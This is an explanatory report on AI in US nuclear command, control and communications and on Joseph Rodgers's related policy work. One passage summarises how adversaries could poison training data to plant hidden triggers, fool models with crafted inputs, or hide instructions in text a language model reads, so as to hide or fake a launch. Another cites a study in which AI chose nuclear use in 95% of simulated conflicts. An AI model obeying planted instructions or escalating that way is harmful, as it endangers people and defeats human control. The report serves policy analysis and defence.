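# Joseph Rodgers and co-authors on AI in nuclear command, control and communications

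## What nuclear command, control and communications do, and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the sensors, networks, procedures and people that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. In the United States they connect the president to missile silos, submarines and bombers. The equipment includes warning satellites, Arctic radars, flying command posts and radio transmitters that can reach submerged submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems. Much of NC3 dates from the Cold War, and the Department of Defense is now replacing many parts of it. Agahi (2026) observes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that this programme has made how to bring in artificial intelligence a more pressing question.

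Joseph Rodgers, who works on this modernization, is deputy director and senior fellow of the Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS lists his research fields as the nuclear non-proliferation regime, US nuclear modernization and open-source intelligence. He has a master's degree in nonproliferation and terrorism studies and is a doctoral student in biodefense at George Mason University. PONI publishes on nuclear policy and runs workshops that bring together a new generation of technical, military and policy specialists.

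One of those workshops, at US Strategic Command in 2019, led to a brief by three of Rodgers's predecessors and colleagues at the programme. There Hersman, Brewer and Claeys (2020), in *NC3*, give the five functions that the Pentagon assigned to the system in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy:

1. detection, warning and attack characterization (establishing what is coming, from where and at what);
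2. nuclear planning;
3. decision-making conferencing;
4. reception of presidential orders;
5. management and direction of forces.

Nuclear command, control and communications must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Engineers call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control, and a measure that strengthens one can weaken the other.

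### From a heat signature to a launch crew

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a Federation of American Scientists study by a former Pentagon space policy adviser, gives the most detailed recent public account of the path from warning to launch. It works through a hypothetical Russian first strike. Infrared satellites would probably detect the launch first, from the heat of rocket exhaust. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the shortest routes over the pole, and radars in Massachusetts and California scan for missiles launched from submarines. Warning time may be only 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and a few minutes for one launched from a nearby submarine.

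The United States looks to confirm a threat with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, a practice called dual phenomenology. The Pentagon issued guidance on it after two false alarms, one caused by a training tape at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in 1979 and one by a failed computer chip in 1980. Public accounts differ on how strictly the rule applies. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology in California, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that the system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president.

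Software then turns detections into an assessment. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system merges the raw feeds, and software calculates each incoming weapon's trajectory, probable point of impact and time left before impact. Analysts compare the tracks with intelligence databases to judge whether the alarm is genuine. During the Cold War, the United States assigned this work to NORAD and kept it separate from the command that would have carried out a strike, so that no single organization could move from warning to launch.

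Senior people join in stages. An initial conference weighs the warning data. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference confirms the launch and coordinates a response, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. Secure lines connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the participants follow a script. The staging mattered in 1979, when the training-tape alarm reached a threat assessment conference but officers never raised it to a missile attack conference.

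The president makes the decision and, as Hersman and colleagues note, does not need military advisers or Congress to agree. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and secure communications equipment. The president uses codes on a card to prove their identity, then chooses either a prepared strike or an option that planners have adapted to the crisis.

Staff at the National Military Command Center, working with Strategic Command, convert that choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code. They send it by several routes at once, including satellite, ultra-high-frequency radio and very-low-frequency radio. Only very low frequencies penetrate seawater to any useful depth, so submarines receive one-way broadcasts from about ten fixed transmitter sites. If an attack destroys those sites, Navy E-6B aircraft can relay the order through long trailing antennas.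 Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together to carry out the order. Most US weapons also have electronic locks that need a further code. Bombers can still turn back after take-off, but nobody can disable a land-based missile in flight.

Hersman and colleagues describe this system as having two layers. The "thick line" serves day-to-day operations and crises. The "thin line" is the smaller set of links that must survive a nuclear attack and keep the president, the secretary of defense and the commanders connected.

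### Rules, machine learning and language models

Computers have been part of this path since the 1950s. The SAGE air-defence network processed radar data to track bombers and guide interceptors. Early-warning radars filtered clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellite software could separate the infrared signature of a missile plume from its background. Almost all of this was rule-based automation, in which programmers write the instructions in advance, for example to raise an alert when a heat source exceeds a set brightness and follows a ballistic trajectory. The same input always yields the same output. Expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to new cases, are also rule-based. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that security planners have preferred such software because they can follow and verify its reasoning.

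A machine learning program works out its own rule from examples instead of following one written by engineers. Engineers give it many examples, such as infrared recordings of rocket launches and of sunlight reflecting off clouds, and it adjusts its internal values until it separates the two well. Deep learning does this with many layers of calculation and is good at analyzing images, speech and radio or acoustic signals. The output is typically a score or a probability, and even the engineers may struggle to explain why a particular input received it.

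Large language models are deep-learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text. Unlike a plume detector, they can summarize intelligence reports or draft three courses of action in plain English. They can also give different answers to the same question.

Writers on NC3 use "AI" for everything from threshold rules to language models. AI in this broad sense has been part of nuclear command for decades, but readers can infer very little from that about whether anyone has put a modern model there.

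### Four places where AI could enter

**Early warning.** The software would use satellite infrared data and radar returns to classify a detection as a missile launch or something harmless, identify its type and estimate its course, with a confidence level. Rule-based programs already do a version of this. Machine learning might handle difficult cases better, and Hays mentions that it could help distinguish space debris and solar reflections from real threats. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

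**Data fusion** combines the separate tracks from satellites, radars and aircraft with signals intelligence and other reporting to produce one assessment of what is in the air. The task is getting harder because the Pentagon is moving from a few large warning satellites towards many smaller ones, and some of the new networks lack the certification that nuclear systems traditionally need. Hays asks how much weight to give their lower-quality data. Developers have to settle that question when they design the fusion software, long before a crisis.

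**Decision support** comes later, around the time of the conference. A program could take in the fused assessment, the readiness of US forces, existing war plans and intelligence reports, then produce a summary, a short list of options and a forecast of how the adversary would respond to each. Hays compares this to a wargame running in near real time. Language models fit this function most naturally because so much of the material is text. Saltini and colleagues treat adaptive targeting as a separate function, in which software re-ranks targets as intelligence changes and might prepare firing solutions for officers to approve. It is closely related to decision support because the ranking shapes the options that reach the president.

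**Communications** matter at every stage, and most of all once an attack has begun. The software would monitor which transmitters, satellites and relay aircraft still work and where jamming or intrusion is under way, then produce a new route for the message. The attraction is speed, since human operators cannot reroute traffic across a damaged network in seconds. But unlike a warning or a list of options, which goes to a person who can doubt it, a change of route could take effect before anyone has looked at it.

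AI might also enter NC3 indirectly, through systems shared with conventional forces. Hersman and colleagues point out that every NC3 asset named in the 2018 review also serves conventional forces, except the controls on the weapons' delivery systems. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the military's main effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons with AI, is a conventional programme, but Hays considers its tools for threat detection and information sharing directly relevant to NC3. Where both missions use the same satellite or data link, software that engineers install for the conventional mission could affect what nuclear commanders receive, even if nobody intended to put AI into nuclear command.

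Russia, like the United States, has a large network from the Cold War. China's is simpler, and Saltini and colleagues expect China to install new technology faster because its engineers have less old hardware to work around.

### What public sources report as already in use

The most definite reports of AI use concern detection and tracking. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), Sylvia Mishra says systems feeding into NC3 already use AI in sensors to identify and track threats, and to find anomalies in intelligence feeds. Mishra and Reiner describe the AI in NC3 so far as narrow, meaning each tool performs one bounded task. They say missile early warning relies on rule-based AI whose results human operators validate. Agahi, writing in November 2026, calls the existing early-warning technology semi-automated.

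The best-known example of data fusion is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. The report on it dates from March 2021, and although Pathfinder helps NORAD monitor airspace, it may not be part of the chain that would confirm a nuclear attack. For later steps, Saltini and colleagues list automatic reporting of the readiness of nuclear forces, software that lays out options and consequences for leaders, and programs that compose an emergency action message once a person has decided. These are all automation, but the description gives no reason to think that they involve machine learning.

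There is much less evidence for newer models. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use" AI to speed up human decision-making, with people keeping authority over nuclear use. He spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" it in the nuclear systems architecture, which describes a plan. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3. By September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as under way. Both statements can be true, because a great deal of AI could be added to sensors and networks before anyone decided whether to use it in the critical nodes.

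Saltini and colleagues go further and think it highly likely that integration of cutting-edge AI has begun. They base this partly on partnerships between AI companies and the US nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI agreed to let cleared researchers there test its reasoning models, and Anthropic worked with the government to assess what its models could do in the nuclear domain. But the laboratories do research and evaluate models rather than command nuclear forces, and neither arrangement shows a language model at work in NC3. The primer also expects AI in a Navy data link, though it acknowledges that the manufacturer does not mention AI. It explains that it inferred some uses from public documents because much of the system is secret.

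Nobody outside government can say what share of NC3 is secret. The number of systems is also uncertain, with Mishra giving a figure of about 204 and the Congressional Research Service 250. Hays notes that the directives on certifying NC3 systems are classified, so outsiders cannot check what standard an AI component would have to meet. The procedures for passing command to an airborne general if the ground centres fail are also secret, and there are no unclassified details of the modern electronic locks. Older editions of the Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* gave more detail than newer ones about how emergency action messages travel and who controls them.

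## What Rodgers and co-authors have written and recommended

Rodgers does not appear to have published a paper about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Other people produced PONI's work on AI. Heather Williams, the programme's director, opened CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) on AI in NC3, and Andrew Fishberg wrote about AI in arms control for a collection that CSIS published in December 2025. The collection's editor thanks Rodgers and other colleagues for proofreading and feedback, but this is not evidence of Rodgers's own view of AI.

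Rodgers's signed work covers the replacement of US nuclear weapons and their command systems, the ways a nuclear war could begin, and disinformation. It contains almost nothing about AI, but it deals with several problems that other writers now hope AI will solve or fear it will make worse.

### Command systems in the modernization debate

*Nuclear Modernization under Competing Pressures* (Hersman and Rodgers, 2021), a brief for the incoming Biden administration, is the text that comes closest to NC3. Rebecca Hersman directed PONI at the time, and Rodgers was a program manager there. The government planned to replace or refurbish nearly every part of the arsenal over two decades, including the command system. The most heated debate was over the land-based missiles.

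The Air Force wanted a new missile to replace the Minuteman III, which it first fielded in 1970. Opponents thought that submarines made the new missile unnecessary and that keeping land-based missiles on permanent alert raised the risk of a launch by accident or miscalculation. Supporters answered that missiles in silos force an attacker to commit to a large strike deep inside the United States. Some opponents suggested testing the old missiles less often, deploying fewer than 400 of them, and putting off the decision on a replacement.

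Hersman and Rodgers objected to the delay partly because of NC3. The missiles depend on launch facilities and launch control centres that need their own upgrades, and those upgrades have to fit the new command system. They wrote that many proposals for keeping the Minuteman did not explain how to separate the missile from that work. The same applies to software, since a new tool in one part of NC3 has to work with much older equipment elsewhere.

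They also noted that NC3 modernization had support from both parties because people worried about whether the system could withstand future cyberattacks. They did not discuss what kind of software it should use. The brief's only reference to anything like AI is the inclusion of autonomous weapons in a list of strategic threats, along with hypersonic missiles, advanced conventional strike, space and cyber. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. They differ from a program that classifies a radar track for an officer, so listing them as a threat does not establish a position on AI in nuclear command.

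Hersman and Rodgers made three recommendations:

- Set feasible timelines and realistic costs, with contingency plans for delay. Their example of the danger was the plan to make 80 plutonium pits (the cores of nuclear warheads) a year by 2030. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, had found no precedent for even starting production at the second planned site by then.
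- Consult Congress and allies. Britain was building a replacement warhead at the same time as the United States, for example, and cancelling the American one could have upset the British schedule.
- Place any review of nuclear policy within the Pentagon's wider strategy. This included improving conventional-nuclear integration, meaning the planning, equipping or running of the two kinds of force together, and finding better ways to detect and manage the risk of escalation.

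The last of these has the most direct bearing on NC3, though the brief gives no detail on how to carry it out.

Rodgers returned to modernization in a chapter on the United States for *Strategic Trends 2025* (Adamopoulos and colleagues 2025), a PONI survey of nuclear affairs. Rodgers objects that officials designed the programme in about 2010, before they anticipated China's build-up or knew the full extent of Russia's. The chapter cites the bipartisan congressional commission that in 2023 judged the programme necessary but insufficient, and suggests that the United States may need more theatre nuclear forces, which are intended for a regional war.

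The chapter mentions command systems only in a list of things to refurbish. It brings up early warning when discussing a Chinese experiment with fractional orbital bombardment, in which a warhead travels part of the way around the Earth in orbit. Rodgers writes that this makes traditional warning and response harder. A warhead in orbit need not take the short polar route that the northern radars cover, so the problem starts with sensor coverage, and better software could only partly make up for it.

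The chapter's figure for modernization spending needs correcting. Rodgers writes that the country will spend $1.7 trillion "over the next decade", but Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, gives the same sum for 30 years. The longer period is far more plausible, since Hersman and Rodgers had described a programme lasting two decades. The sum works out to $170 billion a year over ten years, or about $57 billion a year over 30.

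The chapter also mistakenly uses "sole authority" for a proposed doctrine under which nuclear weapons would exist mainly or only to deter nuclear attack. That doctrine is usually called "sole purpose". The mistake could mislead readers interested in command, because "sole authority" normally means the president's power to order nuclear use without anyone else's approval. A sole-purpose doctrine would not change that power.

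### Who wrote what in *Strategic Trends 2025*

CSIS's *Nuclear Issues* page lists ten authors for the volume. Its chapters stand alone, and people other than Rodgers wrote most of the material on technology. The table credits authors according to the chapter signatures where possible, and otherwise according to the division of work described in the introduction.

| Part | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
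| Foreword | Pranay Vaddi | Nuclear trends, including automation |
| Introduction | Nicholas Adamopoulos, Doreen Horschig, Reja Younis | Plan of the volume |
| The United States | Joseph Rodgers | Policy and modernization |
| China | Nicholas Adamopoulos | Expansion of the arsenal |
| Chapter 8 | Diya Ashtakala, Doreen Horschig | US assurances to allies |
| Chapter 9 | Bailey Schiff | Erosion of arms control and nonproliferation |
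| Chapter 10 | Reja Younis | New conventional weapons and escalation |
| Chapter 11 | Joseph Rodgers | Paths to nuclear use |
| Conclusion | Heather Williams | What to watch in 2026 |

Lachlan MacKenzie and Catherine Murphy are the other two authors.

*Perceptions and Paths for Nuclear Use*, Rodgers's Chapter 11 as printed, makes a different argument from the one described in the introduction. Adamopoulos, Horschig and Younis write in the introduction that Rodgers deals with the erosion of the firebreak, the recognized boundary between conventional and nuclear war, and shows how integrating conventional and nuclear systems could open erratic new routes to escalation. The chapter does not discuss shared satellites and command networks, or AI. In the closing section, "The Importance of Integration", Rodgers argues for integrating arms control with modernization.

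### Three paths to nuclear use

In the chapter, Rodgers argues that governments prepare for the kind of nuclear war they expect, and he describes three kinds that have shaped US policy.

Early in the Cold War, Americans feared a surprise attack, a "bolt from the blue" like Pearl Harbor. The government responded with hardened silos, submarines on constant patrol and bombers on alert. In the 1970s it added systems to detect and track missile launches, which made it possible to launch on warning, firing land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them. Rodgers presents this as a gain in survivability. Launch on warning also made accurate warnings far more important, because a president who acts on a false alarm cannot recall the missiles. The chapter doesn't discuss this risk or mention the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

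The second path is accidental or unauthorized use. Rodgers counts at least 32 accidents with US nuclear weapons since 1950 and describes the safeguards engineers developed. The most important for command is the permissive action link, an electronic lock invented in the 1960s. These locks let the military disperse weapons so that more would survive an attack, while political leaders kept the final decision.

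Rodgers comes closest to making a case for human control in writing approvingly of safeguards and strict procedures that reserve the launch decision for heads of state. But the dangers Rodgers considers there are technical malfunction, human error, a disobedient crew member or a terrorist. A coded lock protects against those, but not against a leader who follows the proper procedure and orders a launch because software has misread a sensor.

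Policymakers today worry most about a conventional war turning nuclear. Rodgers points to Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine and to the possibility that Russia would use a small nuclear weapon to shock an opponent into stopping. China adds uncertainty because it may be moving towards launch on warning.

Most of the chapter's recommendations concern this third path. Rodgers wants the United States to strengthen its theatre forces because of an imbalance in Europe, where, by Rodgers's figures, Russia's roughly 1,477 shorter-range nuclear weapons outnumber the American ones about ten to one. Rodgers supports a nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines and a larger role for dual-capable aircraft, which can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Rodgers also wants the United States to reassure allies who doubt its commitment and to work harder to end wars between large military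 powers before they escalate.

Rodgers recommends that the leaders of the P5 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly repeat the Reagan-Gorbachev declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. He writes that the five have made such statements only at the working level, and that one from the leaders would carry more authority. But the five governments had already issued the same declaration in January 2022, under the title "Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States". The proposal contains no pledge about AI or about keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions.

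### The firebreak and shared systems

Rodgers's colleagues, not Rodgers himself, describe the danger mentioned in the introduction. Vaddi warns in the foreword that important conventional and nuclear infrastructure is often located together, and that drones, cyber weapons and long-range missiles can now threaten nuclear forces. A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons may feel pressure to use them first.

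Shared command systems could produce the same pressure by mistake. Hersman, Brewer and Claeys showed in 2020 how much of NC3 also serves conventional forces. If one side jams a communications satellite to slow a conventional campaign, and that satellite also carries nuclear orders, the other side loses part of its nuclear command and cannot easily tell whether that was the aim.

The evidence from recent wars seems more reassuring. The chapter on drones that comes before Rodgers's describes two cases in which the firebreak held. India and Pakistan used drones against each other in May 2025 but stopped short of full-scale war, which the chapter attributes to both countries understanding where it could lead. Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web struck bombers that are part of Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons or even a major conventional attack. The chapter's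 explanation is that Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so it had no reason to fear losing the ability to retaliate.

That explanation is convincing for bombers but much less so for command systems. A country that loses some bombers can rely on its missiles, but losing its warning satellites or its links to the forces affects all its weapons at once. Neither case tested the second situation. The chapter's recommendations allow for this difference. They include drone exclusion zones around command-and-control sites, hotlines between militaries to verify drone incidents quickly, and decentralized command networks with enough spare capacity to order retaliation after a drone attack.

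Hersman and Rodgers's earlier call for better conventional-nuclear integration seems to conflict with these warnings. The two can be reconciled if integration means that conventional and nuclear planners work together, so that a commander who proposes to strike a radar knows whether it also warns of nuclear attack. Putting both missions on the same network is a separate choice that could bring AI from conventional systems into NC3. Hersman and Rodgers did not say which they meant. Rodgers's support for dual-capable aircraft in 2025 suggests that he has no general objection to equipment that serves both missions.

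### Disinformation and false warning

Corrupted information is the subject of Rodgers's *Information Pollution and What It Means for Arms Control* (2024), which follows three Russian campaigns.

The first concerned Douma, a Syrian town where the Syrian military dropped gas cylinders on residential areas in April 2018, killing between 40 and 70 people. Russian and Syrian officials and state media put out contradictory accounts, which networks of trolls and bots spread. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which investigates such attacks, took almost a year to publish its final report, and false accounts circulated freely in the meantime.

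Starting in October 2021, Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which funded research there on biosafety and medical countermeasures, responded with fact sheets and videos. Rodgers thinks these did little good, partly because the agency was the target of the accusation and few influential outsiders vouched for it.

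The third campaign was about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States began raising concerns with Moscow about a Russian missile in 2013 but did not publicly explain the violation in concrete terms until November 2018, because it did not want to reveal its intelligence sources. Russia used those years to deny the charge and accuse the United States of cheating. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

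Rodgers concludes that the side spreading disinformation has the advantage because it can try dozens of stories and push whichever one catches on, while the side that answers has to establish the facts. The campaigns were most effective when Americans repeated them. Rodgers recommends that the United States act against disinformation before it spreads, and that officials declassify evidence faster where this would not harm security. Rodgers also emphasizes the work of open-source investigators such as Bellingcat, which used photographs and videos from social media to work out where and when the Douma attack happened. Rodgers admits that it is hard to establish how much any of the campaigns changed policy.

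The closest the three case studies come to AI is the bots in the Douma case, which amplified stories that people had made up. Rodgers does not discuss AI-generated images or false data inside a warning network. The remedies would also be difficult to apply to missile warnings. The *New York Times* published an augmented-reality reconstruction of the Douma attack more than two months later, whereas officers who receive a missile warning may have less than half an hour. A second source that the deceiver does not control is still valuable, and checking a missile warning with two kinds of sensor works on the same principle.

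In July 2026, after China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific, Rodgers, Bonny Lin and Leon Li published a commentary whose title, as CSIS lists it, stresses the importance of an agreement to notify other countries of ballistic missile launches. Officers who know that a test is coming have a reason to doubt that the launch is an attack. Such an agreement would therefore address one cause of false alarms, whether a person or a program made the first assessment.

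### Co-authors and reception

Heather Williams is Rodgers's most frequent co-author. CSIS lists three reports they wrote with other colleagues in 2023: one on whether nuclear disarmament can be made irreversible, one on the future of US nuclear guarantees to allies, and a set of responses by younger experts to *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, a book on deterrence. The report on guarantees examined several possible futures and found that the United States had a credibility problem in all of them. It recommended a new approach to consulting, planning, training and operating with allies.

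The British Foreign Office funded their most recent joint study, *Risks of Racing* (Williams, Rodgers and Adamopoulos 2026). The three used historical sources and expert workshops to judge how Russia and China would react to four possible build-ups of US and British forces. They expect both countries to continue their own programmes whatever the West does, but to regard some Western capabilities as more escalatory than others. They advise the United States and its allies to take those perceptions into account. The published summary does not mention AI, but perceptions also matter for new command technology, because an opponent may react to what it believes a system can do.

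There is little public evidence of how other specialists or governments have received this work. A later academic article cites Rodgers and Williams's 2023 journal article on irreversible disarmament, and another research organization's website reposted the summary of the disinformation paper, but neither responds to the arguments. No official document is known to have adopted Rodgers's recommendations on command systems. Journalists consult Rodgers mainly on other subjects. The latest press mentions that CSIS lists, from July to September 2026, all concern Iran's nuclear programme, and most are about satellite images of construction at an underground site called Pickaxe Mountain.

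## Whether AI makes nuclear warning and advice more reliable

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack can miss a real one or report one that isn't happening. Supporters of AI in NC3 expect it to reduce both errors, and to give leaders better advice and more time to act on it. Critics accept AI for many routine jobs around nuclear forces, but argue that a nuclear crisis would be unfamiliar, confusing and full of deliberate deception, conditions that machine learning handles badly.

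### More data than people can read

General Cotton made the military case for AI that October in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*. He said Strategic Command could not use all its data because formats were incompatible and new software took a long time to get approved. He wanted staff to stop entering data by hand and let machines analyze and display it. The command was also developing AI tools to support decisions that people would still make. 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* criticized the speech for its buzzwords and lack of specifics.

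Cotton gave a more concrete account a month later, at the event transcribed in CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024). Cotton argued that without AI, terabytes of data would "hit the floor" because staff could not get through them. If a president asked how to carry out a particular order, Cotton would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. Missiles already in the air would leave less than a couple of hours to respond, so this benefit applies to a crisis that builds up over days. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told the same audience that nuclear use would most likely grow out of a regional conflict of that sort.

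Sarah Mineiro, a space specialist and former congressional staff member, argued that the president might gain a few more minutes to decide if computers did the pattern recognition. Software cannot change a missile's flight time, so those minutes would have to come from the time people now spend sorting signals and working out trajectories. There seems to be no published estimate of the time saved.

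The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists. Participants worried that fast analysis would push leaders to decide faster instead of giving them more time. They also pointed out that governments can gain decision time in other ways, such as by changing doctrine, and that the United States had no known method for comparing those options with AI.

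In discussing false alarms, Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest it is broken. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

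AI could also reroute orders around damaged links and, the workshop participants added, verify a sender's identity. Rerouting is easier to test than most uses of AI in NC3, because engineers can switch off links in an exercise and see whether the message arrives. But rerouting matters most when communications are degraded, and Mishra and Reiner list safe autonomous operation in those conditions among the problems that remain technically difficult.

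### Forecasting what an opponent will do

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, proposes a different use for AI in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026). He wants a model that would predict how an adversary's leaders would react to American moves. The Pentagon would supply it with profiles of Chinese leaders, China's assumed objectives, the forces on each side and what each side has at stake.

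Peters gives a hypothetical forecast of how China would respond to a conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan. The forecast gives a 68% chance that China attacks US bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons, a 20% chance that it does nothing, a 10% chance that it destroys the Guam base with a nuclear weapon, and a 2% chance that it uses one against Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among others. Peters would not let AI choose targets or courses of action, but argues that if models can predict an adversary better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use them.

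It is hard to see how anyone could establish that events with a forecast probability of 2% happen about 2% of the time. Analysts would need a large number of comparable cases, and the United States has never fought a nuclear-armed China. Wargames can supply more cases, but they record what the players think Chinese leaders would do.

Peters also mentions a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts, and takes it as a reason to leave the decision with people. The result also raises a doubt about the forecasting proposal, because a model that escalates so readily when it plays a leader may overestimate how readily real leaders would escalate.

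Human advisers have no record of past nuclear wars to learn from either, and Peters asks only whether AI would do better than they do. But a president can question an adviser about the reasoning behind a guess, whereas an AI's estimate of "10%" looks like a measurement, so the president may not realize there is a guess to question.

### Missing data and unreadable answers

Engineers have many recordings of rockets from missile tests and space launches, so they can train a program to recognize a rocket plume and check its answers against known launches. But they have no recordings of a nuclear missile attack on the United States, and Agahi notes that judging whether a launch is the start of a war depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

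According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), the Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles in September 1983 after misinterpreting sunlight that passed through cloud. Better classification might have prevented the false alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the warning for two reasons that were not in the sensor data. He thought an American attack would surely involve more than five missiles, and the system was new and relatively untested.

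Officers would also struggle to find out why a model had reached its answer. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that such models capture correlations, not causes. Lin adds that people can recognize a bad output only if they have known facts to check it against. Officers who received a missile warning could not get final confirmation until the warheads either arrived or failed to arrive.

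An opponent could also cause errors on purpose. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes several methods. Someone who tampers with the training data or the code can plant a hidden trigger that makes the model fail later. An attacker without that access can feed the finished system inputs designed to fool it, or hide instructions in text that a language model will read. An enemy might use such methods to hide a launch or fake one. Peacetime testing could easily miss a hidden trigger, since the model behaves normally until the attacker uses it.

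The damage an error does depends on the system around the model. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, attributes the level of risk to three factors: the role of humans, how far an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and AI's effect on the balance between offence and defence. Fusion software that every report must pass through may well be a single point of failure, but a missile classifier is not if officers can compare its output with a separate radar.

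Because of the third factor, keeping AI out of American NC3 would not remove the risk. Lin gives the example of an adversary that uses AI and advanced sensors to find missile submarines, which makes it more tempted to strike first. The CNAS report recommends technical criteria for when and how to keep humans in the loop, and investment in AI that would protect space and computer systems. It does not recommend a general ban.

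### The debate between Mineiro and Scharre

PONI held a debate on the two cases on 24 January 2025. The motion was that the United States should increase its reliance on AI to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems. Mineiro spoke for the motion, and Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, spoke against it.

Mineiro defended the use of AI in all of NC3 except the automatic release of nuclear weapons, but admitted that this position was probably a little exaggerated for the sake of debate. Mineiro argued that AI was already used in chip design, signal processing and missile-warning analysis, and that it could give the president more time to decide and improve wargames, exercises and force planning.

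Scharre called AI far too unreliable for a task with no tolerance for failure. A model that is right 80 or 90 percent of the time may be good enough in many fields, Scharre argued, but not in this one. Nuclear command cannot learn from real-world use and accidents, as self-driving cars did. Scharre worried most about a system that performs well in peacetime, earns its operators' trust and then fails in a war unlike anything in its training data. Scharre recalled that in 2003 the highly automated Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while people were nominally in control.

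Both conceded points under questioning. Mineiro accepted that training data can be biased and had no easy answer to automation bias. In reply to Heather Williams, Mineiro said investigators could not always trace who was responsible for an error in AI-supported information. Mineiro also ruled out generative AI for planning a nuclear response and said that AI becomes less appropriate as the decision to strike approaches.

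Scharre accepted the use of autopilots, AI in chip design, and computer vision that tracks mobile missile launchers. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University attributed the long history of nuclear accidents to human error. In 2007, for example, the Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Scharre agreed that simple automated checks could help, and said that AI whose workings people truly understood would be a "gamechanger" but was still a long way off.

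The CSIS transcript contains no audience vote. Williams thought the debate ended with a bit more agreement than it began with, which seems right. The main remaining dispute was about the warning itself. Mineiro wanted AI to characterize an attack and calculate flight paths because speed is so important for those tasks. Scharre objected to relying on AI for any information that feeds into the decision and might look different in a crisis.

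Scharre's claim that AI cannot adapt to novelty is dated, since models have become far more capable since January 2025. But there is still no data from a nuclear war, and it is no easier to test how models would perform in one.

### When a second sensor helps

Even a very accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one suspicious signal in 100,000 comes from a real attack, and that a sensor catches 99.9% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless signals. Out of 100,000 signals, there would be one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm was a real attack would therefore be about 1%.

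Suppose a second sensor, which fails for entirely different reasons, also reports an attack. It would confirm the real attack but repeat only one in 1,000 of the false alarms. Both sensors would then report about ten real attacks for every false one, so the chance of attack rises to about 91%. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by roughly 1,000 (99.9% divided by 0.1%).

If both sensors share the same fault, the second repeats the first one's mistakes and the chance stays near 1%. Even a small overlap in their faults has a large effect on that chance.

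| Evidence | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm | about 1% |
| Two alarms from fully independent sensors | about 91% |
| Two alarms, where 1 in 100 false alarms has a shared cause | about 48% |
| Two alarms, where 1 in 10 false alarms has a shared cause | about 9% |
| Two alarms from sensors with the same fault | about 1% |

AI could improve these figures, mainly by reducing false alarms. If software cut one sensor's false alarms to a tenth, the chance that a single alarm signals a real attack would rise from 1% to about 9%. Detecting the 0.1% of attacks that the sensor misses would hardly change that chance.

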